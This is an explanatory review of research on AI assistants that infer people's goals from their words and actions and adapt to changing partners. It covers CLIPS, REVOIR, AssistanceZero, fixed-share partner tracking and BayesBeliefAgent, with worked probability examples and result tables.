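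Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that simply collected the most reward. It learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately rational. If a robot assumes the demonstrator is perfectly rational, many different reward functions predict the same path.

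The best strategies provably need to depend only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that posterior. This turns the game into a POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state. The POMDP is still hard to solve, and its solution assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which an assistant can't demand of a person. Most practical methods instead fix a model of how the person behaves and look for the assistant's best response to it, so they depend on that model's accuracy.

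### Instructions as evidence about a plan

People usually tell an assistant only part of what they want. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied how an onlooker combines such instructions with actions. In their maze, a person and a robot work together to reach one of four coloured gems. Each key opens one door of its own colour. The robot can fetch keys and unlock doors, but only the person can pick up a gem.

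In one scene, the person can walk straight to the green gem, but the other three gems and the robot are behind a red door and a blue door. She says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" If she wanted the green gem, she wouldn't need to ask. If she wanted the red gem, she would have asked for the red door instead, which is nearer to it. So the yellow and blue gems become more likely goals before anyone has moved.

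The model treats the team as a single agent with a shared plan, part of which the person says aloud. This avoids nested reasoning about what each player thinks the other believes. Of the 120 people who judged the team's goal, half saw the instructions and half saw only the movements. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.965 with the first group's judgements and 0.925 with the second's. Without the instructions as input, the model's correlation with the first group fell to 0.87.

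Before any movement, people who had seen the instruction gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, while those who had not gave it 0.23. By the end, both groups averaged above 0.9, so in these scenes an instruction mainly helped people reach the right answer sooner. Unlike these people, who only watched, an assistant has to act before the end.

### How CLIPS combines words and actions

CLIPS, short for cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, turns the onlooker into an assistant. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, start with a model of how the person acts and speaks:

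1. She has a goal and works out a joint plan for herself and the assistant. The softmax rule applies to pairs of actions, one for each of them, so cheaper pairs are more likely.
2. She carries out her own part and expects the assistant to carry out the rest.
3. At any step, she may speak. The model looks ahead along her plan, keeps the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and picks a few at random. These form a command in a simple formal language.
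4. She puts the command into ordinary words. A language model that has seen 12 to 18 examples of such translations estimates how probable her exact sentence is.

The language model doesn't choose the goal or decide how to help. It supplies one factor in Bayes' rule. Since several commands could have led to the same sentence, CLIPS adds up the possibilities:

P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

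The posterior then combines the words with everything the person has done:

P(goal | words, her actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | plan) × Π P(her action | state, plan)

CLIPS starts with a prior over 33 values of the rationality parameter β and updates it together with its beliefs about the goal. In the maze, it also considers several ways the person might weigh her own effort against the assistant's, because some people ask for more help than an even split of the work would require.

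Suppose a person wants gem A, B or C, and the assistant starts by treating all three as equally likely. A and B each need a different red key, and C needs a blue one. She asks for "the red key", which is equally likely if she wants A or B and almost impossible if she wants C. She also takes a step that has a probability of 0.7 if she wants A or C and 0.3 if she wants B. From her words alone, the assistant would give A and B a probability of 0.50 each. From the step alone, it would give A and C 0.41 each and B 0.18. Using both, it would give A 0.70 and B 0.30, because her words nearly rule out C and the step favours A over B.

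An assistant can use the same calculation to fill in what an instruction leaves out. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' household scenes, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives". CLIPS infers that she wants three of each. In a maze scene, she asks for one red key but her route has two red doors, so CLIPS fetches two keys.

### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

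The joint plan assigns actions to both the assistant and the person, so an onlooker should use both players' actions as evidence of the person's goal. The assistant, however, should not treat its own actions as evidence.

Suppose goal A requires the assistant's help, goal B doesn't, and the two start out equally probable. At each step, the assistant would stand still with probability 0.1 under the joint plan for A and 0.9 under the plan for B. The assistant has stood still for two steps because it didn't know what to do. If it counts this as evidence about the goal, B becomes 81 times as probable as A, and the assistant concludes that it isn't needed. It then has a reason to keep standing still, which seems to be further evidence for B.

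The assistant stood still because of its own uncertainty. The person's goal had no influence on that choice except through what the assistant had already seen her do and heard her say. The do-operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, expresses this. Someone who sees a barometer fall can expect rain, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand has learned nothing about the weather. Writing do(assistant's actions) marks those actions as set by the assistant, so it can't reason backwards from them to a cause. In the calculation, this replaces one factor:

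- An onlooker multiplies by P(her action, assistant's action | state, plan).
- The assistant multiplies by P(her action | state, plan).

In the example, the probabilities stay at 0.50 each until the person does or says something. The assistant's behaviour can still affect them indirectly, because it changes the situation in which she acts next. If she walks up to a locked door and waits there while the assistant does nothing, her waiting is evidence about her goal.

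Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this criticism of earlier cooperative methods, including Bayesian Delegation, in which each agent infers its own job partly from its own movements. The error probably does less harm in Bayesian Delegation because the agents are still deciding how to divide the work. An agent's own step towards the tomato helps to settle that division, whereas a person's goal is fixed before the assistant moves.

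### Choosing an action that suits several goals

CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. For each goal, it works out what the whole job would cost if the assistant took that action now, and averages these costs using the posterior:

expected cost(action) = Σ P(goal) × cost(action, goal)

In the example above, the posterior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The assistant can fetch A's key, fetch B's key, or open a door that lies on the way to both gems. The total cost is 4 if it fetches the right key and 12 if it fetches the wrong one, because somebody has to go back. If it opens the door first, the total cost is 6 for either goal. Fetching A's key has an expected cost of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4, so opening the door is better even though A is more than twice as likely as B.

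| Probability of A | Fetch A's key | Fetch B's key | Open the shared door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.70 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

The door has the lowest expected loss until the probability of A passes 75%. That threshold depends on the losses assigned to the outcomes. If fetching the wrong key brought the total loss to 20, the assistant would need to be 87.5% sure of A before going for A's key.

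An assistant that picked a goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and helped with only that one would never open the door. Its expected cost would be 7.4. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested this kind of assistant. In one maze, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. One leads to both of the gems she probably wants, and the other leads to only one of them. CLIPS opened the first door, while the assistant that picked a goal at random opened the second about two-thirds of the time.

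### How well CLIPS helped

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the maze, each with four possible goals, and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulated household with goals such as laying the table or collecting ingredients. In each problem, a simulated person took some actions and gave an ambiguous or incomplete instruction, and the assistant then helped finish the job. The table compares CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with a literal assistant that followed the instruction without considering the goal. Precision is the share of the assistant's help that was right, and recall is the share of the right help that it gave.

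| | Probability of the true goal | Precision | Recall | Length of plan relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maze** | | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| **Household** | | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
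| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Literal | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

The person also put in less effort with CLIPS than with the other assistants in the table, which required 18% to 58% more from her. In the maze, the assistant nearly always gave the right help even though it assigned the true goal a probability of only 0.74. Some of the problems didn't contain enough information to identify the goal, but several goals often required the same key or door.

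A hundred people also solved the maze problems, choosing the likely gems and the best way for the robot to help. Their average answers had a correlation of 0.93 with CLIPS's probabilities for the goals and 0.96 with its choices of help. People gave the true goal a probability of 0.67 on average, slightly less than CLIPS did. GPT-4V, a 2023 model that could read images, did far worse than both people and CLIPS, but its result isn't evidence about current models.

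In these tests, CLIPS stopped updating its posterior after the instruction, partly to match what the human raters had seen. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the assistants keep watching, the version that used only actions came much closer to the original CLIPS. In the maze, its recall rose from 0.40 to 0.90, and its plans went from 68% longer than the original's to 15% longer. In the household, its plans were only 3% longer. The instruction therefore helps most early on, before the person's actions have made her goal clear, which agrees with the earlier study of onlookers.

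The simulated person followed a good joint plan and kept to it unless the assistant was clearly not helping, which is close to what CLIPS assumes about people. The human raters showed that CLIPS's inferences look sensible to people, but none of them worked with it. CLIPS also failed in one maze problem where the person's actions didn't suit her real goal. It inferred the wrong gem and confidently gave the wrong help, whereas the assistant that picked a goal at random sometimes picked the right one.

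### What a question is worth

CLIPS can't ask the person what she wants, and the way it chooses actions would give it no good reason to ask even if it could. It uses an approximation called QMDP, which solves an ordinary Markov decision process for each possible goal and averages the results. Each solution assumes that the goal will be known from the next step onwards, whatever the assistant does now.

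In the choice between the two keys, suppose that asking "Which gem?" and standing still each cost 1. If the assistant asks, it can then fetch the right key for a total cost of 5, which beats opening the door at a cost of 6. If it stands still and learns nothing, it will face the same choice again, so the real total is 7. QMDP scores both asking and standing still at 5 because it treats the uncertainty as gone after either action. If asking costs slightly more than standing still, QMDP always selects standing still.

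Solving the full POMDP would fix this, since it accounts for how each action changes what the assistant will know. That is usually impractical, so several newer methods consider only the next question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes one called REVOIR. A language model lists some things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then proposes questions, predicts the answer under each meaning, and updates the weights. REVOIR estimates how good its response would be after each answer and subtracts a penalty for the question and reply. It asks only if the result is higher than its estimate for acting immediately.

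An answer's value of information is the improvement it is expected to bring. In the example, the best action without asking costs 6 and the right key costs 4, so a reliable answer is worth 2. When the probability of A reaches 0.9, the best action without asking costs 4.8, so an answer is worth only 0.8, which is less than the cost of asking. As the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the assistant becomes surer of A, but an answer is still worth 2 because the assistant would open the door if it didn't ask. An assistant that considered only its uncertainty when deciding whether to ask would miss this. It could also ask about things that don't affect the job, such as which of two identical keys the person prefers.

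Sometimes an assistant does better to act and let the person correct it than to ask first. Suppose the person can call out as soon as the assistant heads for the wrong key, so that a mistake brings the total to 6 instead of 12. Fetching A's key then has an expected total of 4.6, less than the 5 for asking first. REVOIR includes such corrections in its calculation. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, it asked fewer clarifying questions when users could correct its answers, and the combined number of clarifying questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose for the other methods tested.

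Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also satisfied about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. That advantage seems to come from seeing examples of other users' preferences. Without them, REVOIR only matched the assistant that always asked, though with one-eleventh of the questions.

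Language models played the users in both tests, so the results don't show how patient real people would be. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting to cook. It also considers only one question at a time, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with another.

*MIGU* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot that handles objects. The robot keeps only the most likely interpretations of an instruction, enough to account for at least 90% of the probability. It then compares carrying out the most likely one with asking a yes-or-no question about a property such as colour or position. This keeps the calculation small, but unlike CLIPS, the robot must either ask or commit to a single interpretation.

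### When a person's action can settle the matter

An assistant can remove doubt quickly by asking, but a person can also do so by choosing an action that shows what she wants. This works only if the assistant expects her to choose actions for that purpose. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how an assistant that reads actions literally can stay wrong about a person's goal whatever she does.

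A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each, with the person going first. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order. The person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that she would certainly do this for the first shape and would do it half the time for the second. The probability of the first shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.33. The robot still considers the second shape more likely, so it puts its block on top, and the first shape can no longer be built. Putting her block on top would have been worse, since that move fits only the second shape.

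A higher β doesn't help, because both actions are perfectly rational for someone who wants the second shape. If the starting probability is below one-third, the person cannot get the shape she wants.

Lazarski and Fisac's robot also assumes that the person knows how a literal robot would interpret her actions. If she wanted the second shape, she would then do better to start on top, because that would leave no doubt about her goal and take no extra effort. So if she places a block at the side and is fully rational in this sense, the robot's probability for the first shape rises to 1.

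They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategies whenever every goal has a distinct signal that the person can send without losing any reward. In such games, QMDP's optimistic assumption that the goal will be known after one step is correct. The proof and the calculations assume ideal players, whereas a real person may put a block at the side without meaning anything by it. Lazarski and Fisac argue, however, that a robot that responds strongly to such cues is at least easier to steer.

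A person and an assistant who work together repeatedly could also learn such signals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient procedures that let both improve with practice. In the long run, they do at least about 63% as well, on average, as the best pair of strategies. They reach this level faster if they start with a shared code linking the person's actions to the assistant's strategies. No efficient procedure can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false.

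### Helping without a list of goals

CLIPS considers every goal on its list, which is practical for four gems or a dozen household jobs. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a far larger problem, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft and only the person can see the plan. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The team gains 1 point each time either player correctly places or removes a block, and loses 1 for each mistake.

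The first attempt used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns by trial and error, and produced assistants that built almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks an assistant places are wrong, so it mainly learns to leave everything alone. PPO also has to learn both what the person wants and how to act on it from the same noisy score.

AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess, and uses a neural network with four outputs. The first suggests actions for the assistant, and the second estimates how well the rest of the game will go. The third gives the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house, and the fourth predicts the person's next action. During training, a tree search uses these predictions to try out possible futures before each move. Because these futures include the person's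 next actions and the updated guess about her house, the search can account for what the assistant will learn, which QMDP can't do.

The assistant therefore doesn't need a list of houses, but it does need a collection of them to practice on and a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Those that combined planning with imitation of recorded players produced the best assistants. With one of these simulated builders, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to predict the builder's next action, much like autocomplete in a code editor, built 2%. Further training on recordings of a human assistant raised this only to 3%, although there were just nine recordings.

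Sixteen people then tested the assistants. Each person practised building a house and then built it four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant trained on the recordings, and with an experienced human player. The order varied, and nobody knew which assistant they had. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on the recordings and 4.0 for the human player.

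This is a small study of one task, but unlike the tests of CLIPS and REVOIR, it measured whether an assistant helped real people while they worked. The assistant couldn't speak or ask questions, so it could learn only from what the builder did. Participants were particularly impressed by its response to corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and the builder broke one or two of them, it broke the others.

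## How does an agent notice and respond when a partner changes behaviour?

The people who tested AssistanceZero each had one house in mind throughout, so a correction only meant that the assistant had guessed wrong. A partner can also change what she is doing. Suppose a robot works in a kitchen with a cook who is washing plates, and its list of skills is washing, chopping and serving. If she puts down the sponge and picks up a knife, she has switched to another skill on the list. If another cook takes over and mostly chops, washing only when the plates run out, both skills are on the list but the robot has not encountered this mix of them. If somebody starts mopping up a spill, that skill is not on the list at all.

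When a cook switches tasks, the robot should stop relying on evidence from before the switch. With a new cook, it should learn how often she does each task. When somebody starts mopping, the robot has to notice that none of its explanations fits well, which Bayes' rule can't do by itself.

### Partners as types

Many agents for ad hoc teamwork keep a list of partner types. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats each type as a black-box program that takes in everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each of the partner's actions. The program might contain inverse planning, a fixed script or a neural network. The agent updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule, looks ahead, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff across the types. It also works out how its beliefs would change, so it can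 choose an action partly to learn from the partner's reaction. The computation grows exponentially as the agent looks further ahead, so it looks only a few steps ahead or samples some of the possible futures.

In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues base the types on past teammates. Their method, PLASTIC, has two versions. One learns a model of each earlier team and uses it to plan. The other learns a policy for working with each earlier team. Mirsky and colleagues explain that this second version chooses among its policies by comparing the latest change in the world with its stored records.

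Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated robot soccer. Independent developers had written these teammates without trying to make them resemble each other, but they were still similar enough for PLASTIC to adapt quickly. It has no useful experience to draw on if a new teammate is unlike any it has met. *RecBayes* (2025) extends this line of work to agents that never see the whole situation. It trains a neural network on records of past interactions to estimate which known team and task the agent is facing.

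Bayesian updating works well if the partner sticks to one type. Albrecht and colleagues prove that if this type is on the agent's list and no type starts with a probability of zero, the agent's predictions eventually become correct, although it may never identify the type. For example, two types might cooperate until someone lets them down and then, with a probability of 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other, stop cooperating for good. Once a partner has stopped, both types behave the same way, so the agent can't tell them apart and no longer needs to.

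The guarantee no longer holds if the partner changes type. Suppose one type always washes, the other always chops, and the cook picks one of the two types at random before every action. Once the robot has seen her do both, its observations are impossible under either type. Both types then have probability zero, so Bayes' rule cannot rescale their probabilities to sum to one.

One alternative is to add the likelihoods of the actions instead of multiplying them. In this example the sums give each type a probability of 0.5, which correctly describes the mix. But adding can go wrong when the partner doesn't change. Suppose she always washes, and the two types on the list are "always washes" and "washes or chops with equal probability". Each time she washes, the first type's sum grows by 1 and the second's by 0.5, so their probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3 however long the robot watches. Multiplying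 would soon give "always washes" a probability close to 1.

Adding is guaranteed to find the right mix of types only if the types rarely choose the same action and each one is almost perfectly predictable. Kitchen skills don't meet these conditions, since a cook who walks towards the sink may be heading for the counter beside it.

### Forgetting at the right speed

Another solution keeps the multiplication but lets a little probability leak back to every type after each action. The fixed-share algorithm does this in two steps:

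w̃(type) ∝ w(type) × P(action | type)^η

new w(type) = (1 − α) × w̃(type) + α/K

Here w is the weight of a type, K is the number of types, η sets how strongly each action counts, and α is the share of the total weight that the algorithm spreads evenly over the K types. With η = 1, this is the same calculation as in Baker and colleagues' model M2, with α in place of the goal-switching probability γ. No type's weight can fall below α/K, so each type can regain weight quickly.

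A value of α that makes the robot forget old evidence faster also makes it more likely to overreact to noise. Suppose the robot considers only washing and chopping, and each step the cook takes has a probability of 0.8 under the skill she is using and 0.2 under the other. She takes 20 steps that look like washing, then switches to chopping. The table shows the probability the robot gives to washing, including the share that leaks back after each step.

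| α | Before the switch | After one chopping step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

With α = 0, the robot is as slow as M1, the model with one fixed goal, and the odds return to even only after the cook takes 20 chopping steps. With α = 0.40, one step is enough. But a cook who is still washing takes a step that looks like chopping one time in five, so the robot would keep dropping a correct estimate. With α = 0.05, the robot needs three steps to notice the switch, and three misleading steps in a row happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The best α depends on how often partners switch and how erratically they move, and the agent may not know either in advance.

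An agent can also estimate directly whether its partner has just changed behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), a robot shares a workspace with another agent that may switch type once, at an unknown time. The robot estimates the partner's current type, its next action, and the probability that it is switching now, and registers a switch when that probability crosses a threshold. This could let the robot slow down before it has worked out the partner's new behaviour. The paper argues that safety depends on the worst detection rate across plausible conditions, because the average can be good even if the robot misses most switches in one condition.

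### Learning the types from data

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed-share updating with learned types, so nobody has to write the types by hand. Its agent, TALENTS, plays a version of *Overcooked* with two recipes, three kinds of cooking station and time limits on orders.

Training starts with recordings of many simulated agents playing together. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress a stretch of an agent's behaviour into a few numbers from which it can predict the agent's next actions. Similar ways of playing get similar numbers, and a standard clustering method divides them into groups, which become the types. The network can also generate actions, so it can simulate a partner of any type. TALENTS trains with these simulated partners and receives the partner's type as input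 each time, so it learns a suitable response to each type.

TALENTS has to infer a new partner's type. It predicts the partner's next action under each type, updates each type's weight with the fixed-share rule, and plays its response to the type with the highest weight.

Li and colleagues tested how TALENTS copes with a switch by replacing the partner halfway through an episode with one that had different preferences. A version without the sharing step failed to update its estimate and earned less in the second half. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes an "irrecoverably strong bias" towards the original partner. The row for α = 0 in the table above shows the same problem.

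TALENTS also did well with 12 simulated partners it had never played with. In three of four kitchens, it outscored both comparison methods regardless of which of three populations supplied the training data. The exception was Forced Coordination, a kitchen that divides the work strictly between the two players. TALENTS scored 34 to 57 there, while an agent trained directly against the population scored 50 to 79. Li and colleagues suspect many of the generated partners were so ineffective in this kitchen that TALENTS rarely earned a reward to learn from. They also ran a study with 119 people.

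The fixed-share rule comes with a guarantee that TALENTS should do no worse with an unfamiliar partner than if it had played its response to the closest type it has learned. This guarantee is useful only if one of the learned types is reasonably close to the partner. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TALENTS generalises only to partners who behave much like those in its training data.

### When nothing on the list fits

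Suppose the robot watches somebody take two steps while mopping. Under the three skills it knows, these steps have likelihoods of 0.02, 0.001 and 0.001. If the skills start out equally probable, the posterior for the first is 0.02/0.022, or 91%. This is not strong evidence that the person is using the first skill, because someone choosing at random among five possible moves would take the same two steps with a probability of 0.04, twice the likelihood under that skill.

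As Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) point out in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, the posterior measures how likely each type is relative to the others on the list, not whether any of them is correct. The raw likelihood isn't enough either, because it shrinks with every action. Ten actions that each had a probability of 0.7 have a joint likelihood of only 0.028, although the partner has done nothing strange. The agent needs to know how likely the evidence should be if the hypothesis were true.

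Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test uses simulation to check whether the agent's hypothesis about its partner fits the partner's actions. The agent generates many sequences of actions from the hypothesis, then scores how well these and the partner's real actions fit it. It rejects the hypothesis if the real score would be very unusual among the simulated ones, with a p-value below 0.01. One score compares the probability of each action taken with that of the most likely action at that moment. Another compares how often the partner took each action overall with how often she would be expected to take it under the hypothesis.

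They first tried the test on partners whose action probabilities changed at random from step to step, in 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each. The agent had the correct hypothesis in half of the interactions. The test was often close to 100% accurate, but it missed most wrong hypotheses when it used only the overall frequencies of actions, because all these partners used every action about equally often over a long period. Adding either of the other scores fixed this, although one combination needed much more evidence when there were many possible actions.

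The test worked less well with partners who reacted to what the agent did. It still usually accepted correct hypotheses, but it often failed to reject wrong ones. It can only check behaviour that the agent sees, so if a hypothesis is wrong about how a colleague reacts to being interrupted, the test can't detect the error until someone interrupts her. Detection improved when the agent acted at random, because this provoked a wider range of reactions, but random actions aren't much help to a team. The interactions were also very long, while a robot in a kitchen may have only a few seconds to notice that something is wrong.

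A simpler remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "she is doing something else", which can treat every action as equally likely. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.1 and the three skills have 0.3 each. After the two mopping steps, the leading skill has a posterior of 57%, compared with 91% without the catch-all, and the catch-all has 38%. If the next two steps fit equally badly, the catch-all becomes the most probable hypothesis, at 57%.

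The catch-all shows the agent that it doesn't understand its partner, but doesn't help it predict what she will do next. The agent could then fall back on maximin, a default plan mentioned by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, and choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. For a robot near somebody with a mop, that may be to stay out of the way. The agent can also wrongly favour the catch-all when a partner is merely clumsy, since clumsy behaviour looks fairly random too.

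To do better than this, the agent has to add a new hypothesis. Albrecht and colleagues give an example of what can happen if it doesn't. A partner chooses left, right, left, right, and the agent has to match its choice once. The only type on the agent's list chooses right, left, right, left, so the agent picks the wrong side every time while expecting to succeed.

Some wrong lists of types do no harm. If the agent had considered "always right" and "left, right, right", both types would have been wrong about the partner but right about the second turn, and the agent would have finished the task on that turn. So a hypothesis has to be accurate only where it affects what the agent does. Because nobody can be sure in advance where that will be, Albrecht and colleagues suggest that one of the types should be a model that learns from the partner's actions. Such a model would soon learn the alternating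 pattern, the posterior would shift towards that model, and the agent would start choosing the correct side. The model would take longer to learn to predict a complicated skill, and the agent would have to act without a good prediction until then.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

An agent can notice a change and still fail to respond to it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish between two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict a partner. They measure it by the difference between the predicted actions and the real ones. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the partner, and they measure it by regret:

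regret = Σ (reward of the best response to this partner − reward received)

The distinction between predicting a partner's behaviour and adapting to it came from an experiment in which language models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama-2 70B predicted this move correctly 96.8% of the time, but still chose its own moves almost evenly. Its average regret, the points it lost compared with the best possible play, was 0.97 per round, while random play would have a regret of 1. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. A basic learning program that kept a table of results had a regret of 0.08.

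Llama-3 70B still did worse than the simple program when its prompt included the opponent's next move. Its regret fell from 0.44 to 0.24, about three times that of the simple program. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 predicted just 64% of the moves but had a regret of only 0.07. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent whose moves depended on earlier rounds.

All of these models are now old, so their scores are no guide to how current models perform. The distinction is still in use, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a gap between knowing and doing. The distinction also affects how to interpret other results, such as the correlations between inverse planning and human judgement, which are evidence only about literal theory of mind.

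An agent such as CLIPS calculates its action from its posterior, so a change in its beliefs automatically affects what it does. A language model receives the prediction about its partner as text and may not use it. An agent may also respond late if it updates its beliefs about its partner at every step but doesn't reconsider a long job until the job is finished.

### BayesBeliefAgent

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, August 2026) presents BayesBeliefAgent, which deals with this last problem. A language model chooses a skill, such as chopping meat or washing a plate, and an ordinary program carries out the moves, which can take up to 30 steps. Normally the language model chooses again only when the skill ends. A separate Bayesian tracker, which doesn't use a language model, watches the partner and can interrupt the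 skill.

The tracker estimates which skill the partner is using:

P(skill | recent actions) ∝ P(skill) × Π P(action | skill)

The recent actions are those since the partner last finished a skill, up to ten. When she finishes one, the tracker adds 1 to that skill's count and starts again with a new prior, in which each skill's probability is proportional to its count plus 1. Suppose there are six skills and the partner has dealt with the plates four times and assembled a dish once. The prior is then 5/11 for plates, 2/11 for assembly and 1/11 for each of the others. The tracker multiplies likelihoods to identify the current skill and counts finished skills to learn the partner's mix, so it doesn't have to use one method for both.

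To calculate P(action | skill), the tracker needs a model of how the partner would carry out each skill. It has no access to the partner's program, so it uses the agent's own and assumes that the partner would move as the agent would if it were using that skill and had seen what the partner has seen. This takes little computation, because the program already exists and the tracker doesn't have to solve a planning problem for each skill. But if a partner takes an unusual route to the sink, the tracker may infer that she isn't going there.

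The tracker tests for surprise before it updates its estimate of which skill the partner is using. It takes the skill that was most probable a moment ago and calculates how likely the partner's recent actions are under that skill. If the result is below 0.04, the actions count as surprising. Updating first could hide the surprise. Suppose the tracker gives washing a probability of 0.8 and chopping 0.2, and the partner's next action has a probability of 0.03 under washing and 0.6 under chopping. The action is surprising under washing because 0.03 is below the threshold. If the tracker updated first, chopping would rise to 83%, and the action would be tested against chopping and pass as expected.

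The test multiplies the probabilities of all the recent actions and compares the product with a fixed threshold of 0.04, so it becomes stricter as actions accumulate. A single action fails only if its probability is below 0.04, but ten actions with a probability of 0.7 each also fail, because their joint likelihood is 0.028. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's simulated comparison would allow for this.

Since one odd action may mean nothing, a contradiction leads to an interruption only if four other conditions hold:

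- The most probable skill has stayed the same for three updates.
- It had a probability of at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill.
- It has not interrupted itself within the last six steps.

The agent then drops what it is doing, and the language model chooses a new skill using the updated probabilities.

These rules suit a partner who moves from one known skill to another. If she starts mopping, which isn't one of the known skills, the surprise test may well detect that the old estimate no longer fits. But the planner's new posterior still covers only the known skills, so it may choose a job that complements something she isn't doing. The confidence test wouldn't prevent this in the earlier example, because 91% would easily pass.

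### What interrupting achieved

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in three kitchens, called Open, Ring and Forced Coordination, with 12 simulated partners trained to prefer different jobs. One group differed in how strongly they preferred plating and washing, another in chopping and cooking rice, and the third in fetching mushrooms and rice. They mainly compared the agent with ProAgent, a language-model planner that predicts its partner's intentions but doesn't interrupt a skill when the partner changes behaviour. Both agents used GPT-4o in the results below.

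| | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identified the partner's skill** | | | |
| BayesBeliefAgent | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| ProAgent | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| **Failed to act on a correct belief** | | | |
| BayesBeliefAgent | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| ProAgent | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| **Chose a useful skill within three steps of a contradiction** | | | |
| BayesBeliefAgent | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
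| ProAgent | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

In the Open kitchen, the two agents were equally good at identifying what the partner was doing, but BayesBeliefAgent failed to act on a correct belief half as often as the other agent. Riemer and colleagues call identifying a partner's behaviour literal theory of mind and acting on that knowledge functional theory of mind, so BayesBeliefAgent was better only at the functional kind.

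It is unclear which agent the comparison figures belong to. An appendix gives the same results for each group of partners, and its caption describes the other agent as BayesBeliefAgent with interruptions switched off. The differences also exactly match those reported elsewhere for that version. If the caption is right, the comparison is a better test of interruption, because the two agents differ only in whether interruptions are switched on.

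The measure of failure is also rather crude. Goel and colleagues decided in advance which jobs complement each other, regardless of the kitchen or the current situation. Doing the same job as the partner always counts as a failure, even if two orders are waiting and both need chopped meat.

Interrupting at the right moment greatly reduced replanning. The next table shows the results for 2,400-step episodes in the Open kitchen with partners from the plating and washing group.

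| When the agent replans mid-skill | Replans per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| After a contradiction (BayesBeliefAgent) | 2 | 1,533 |
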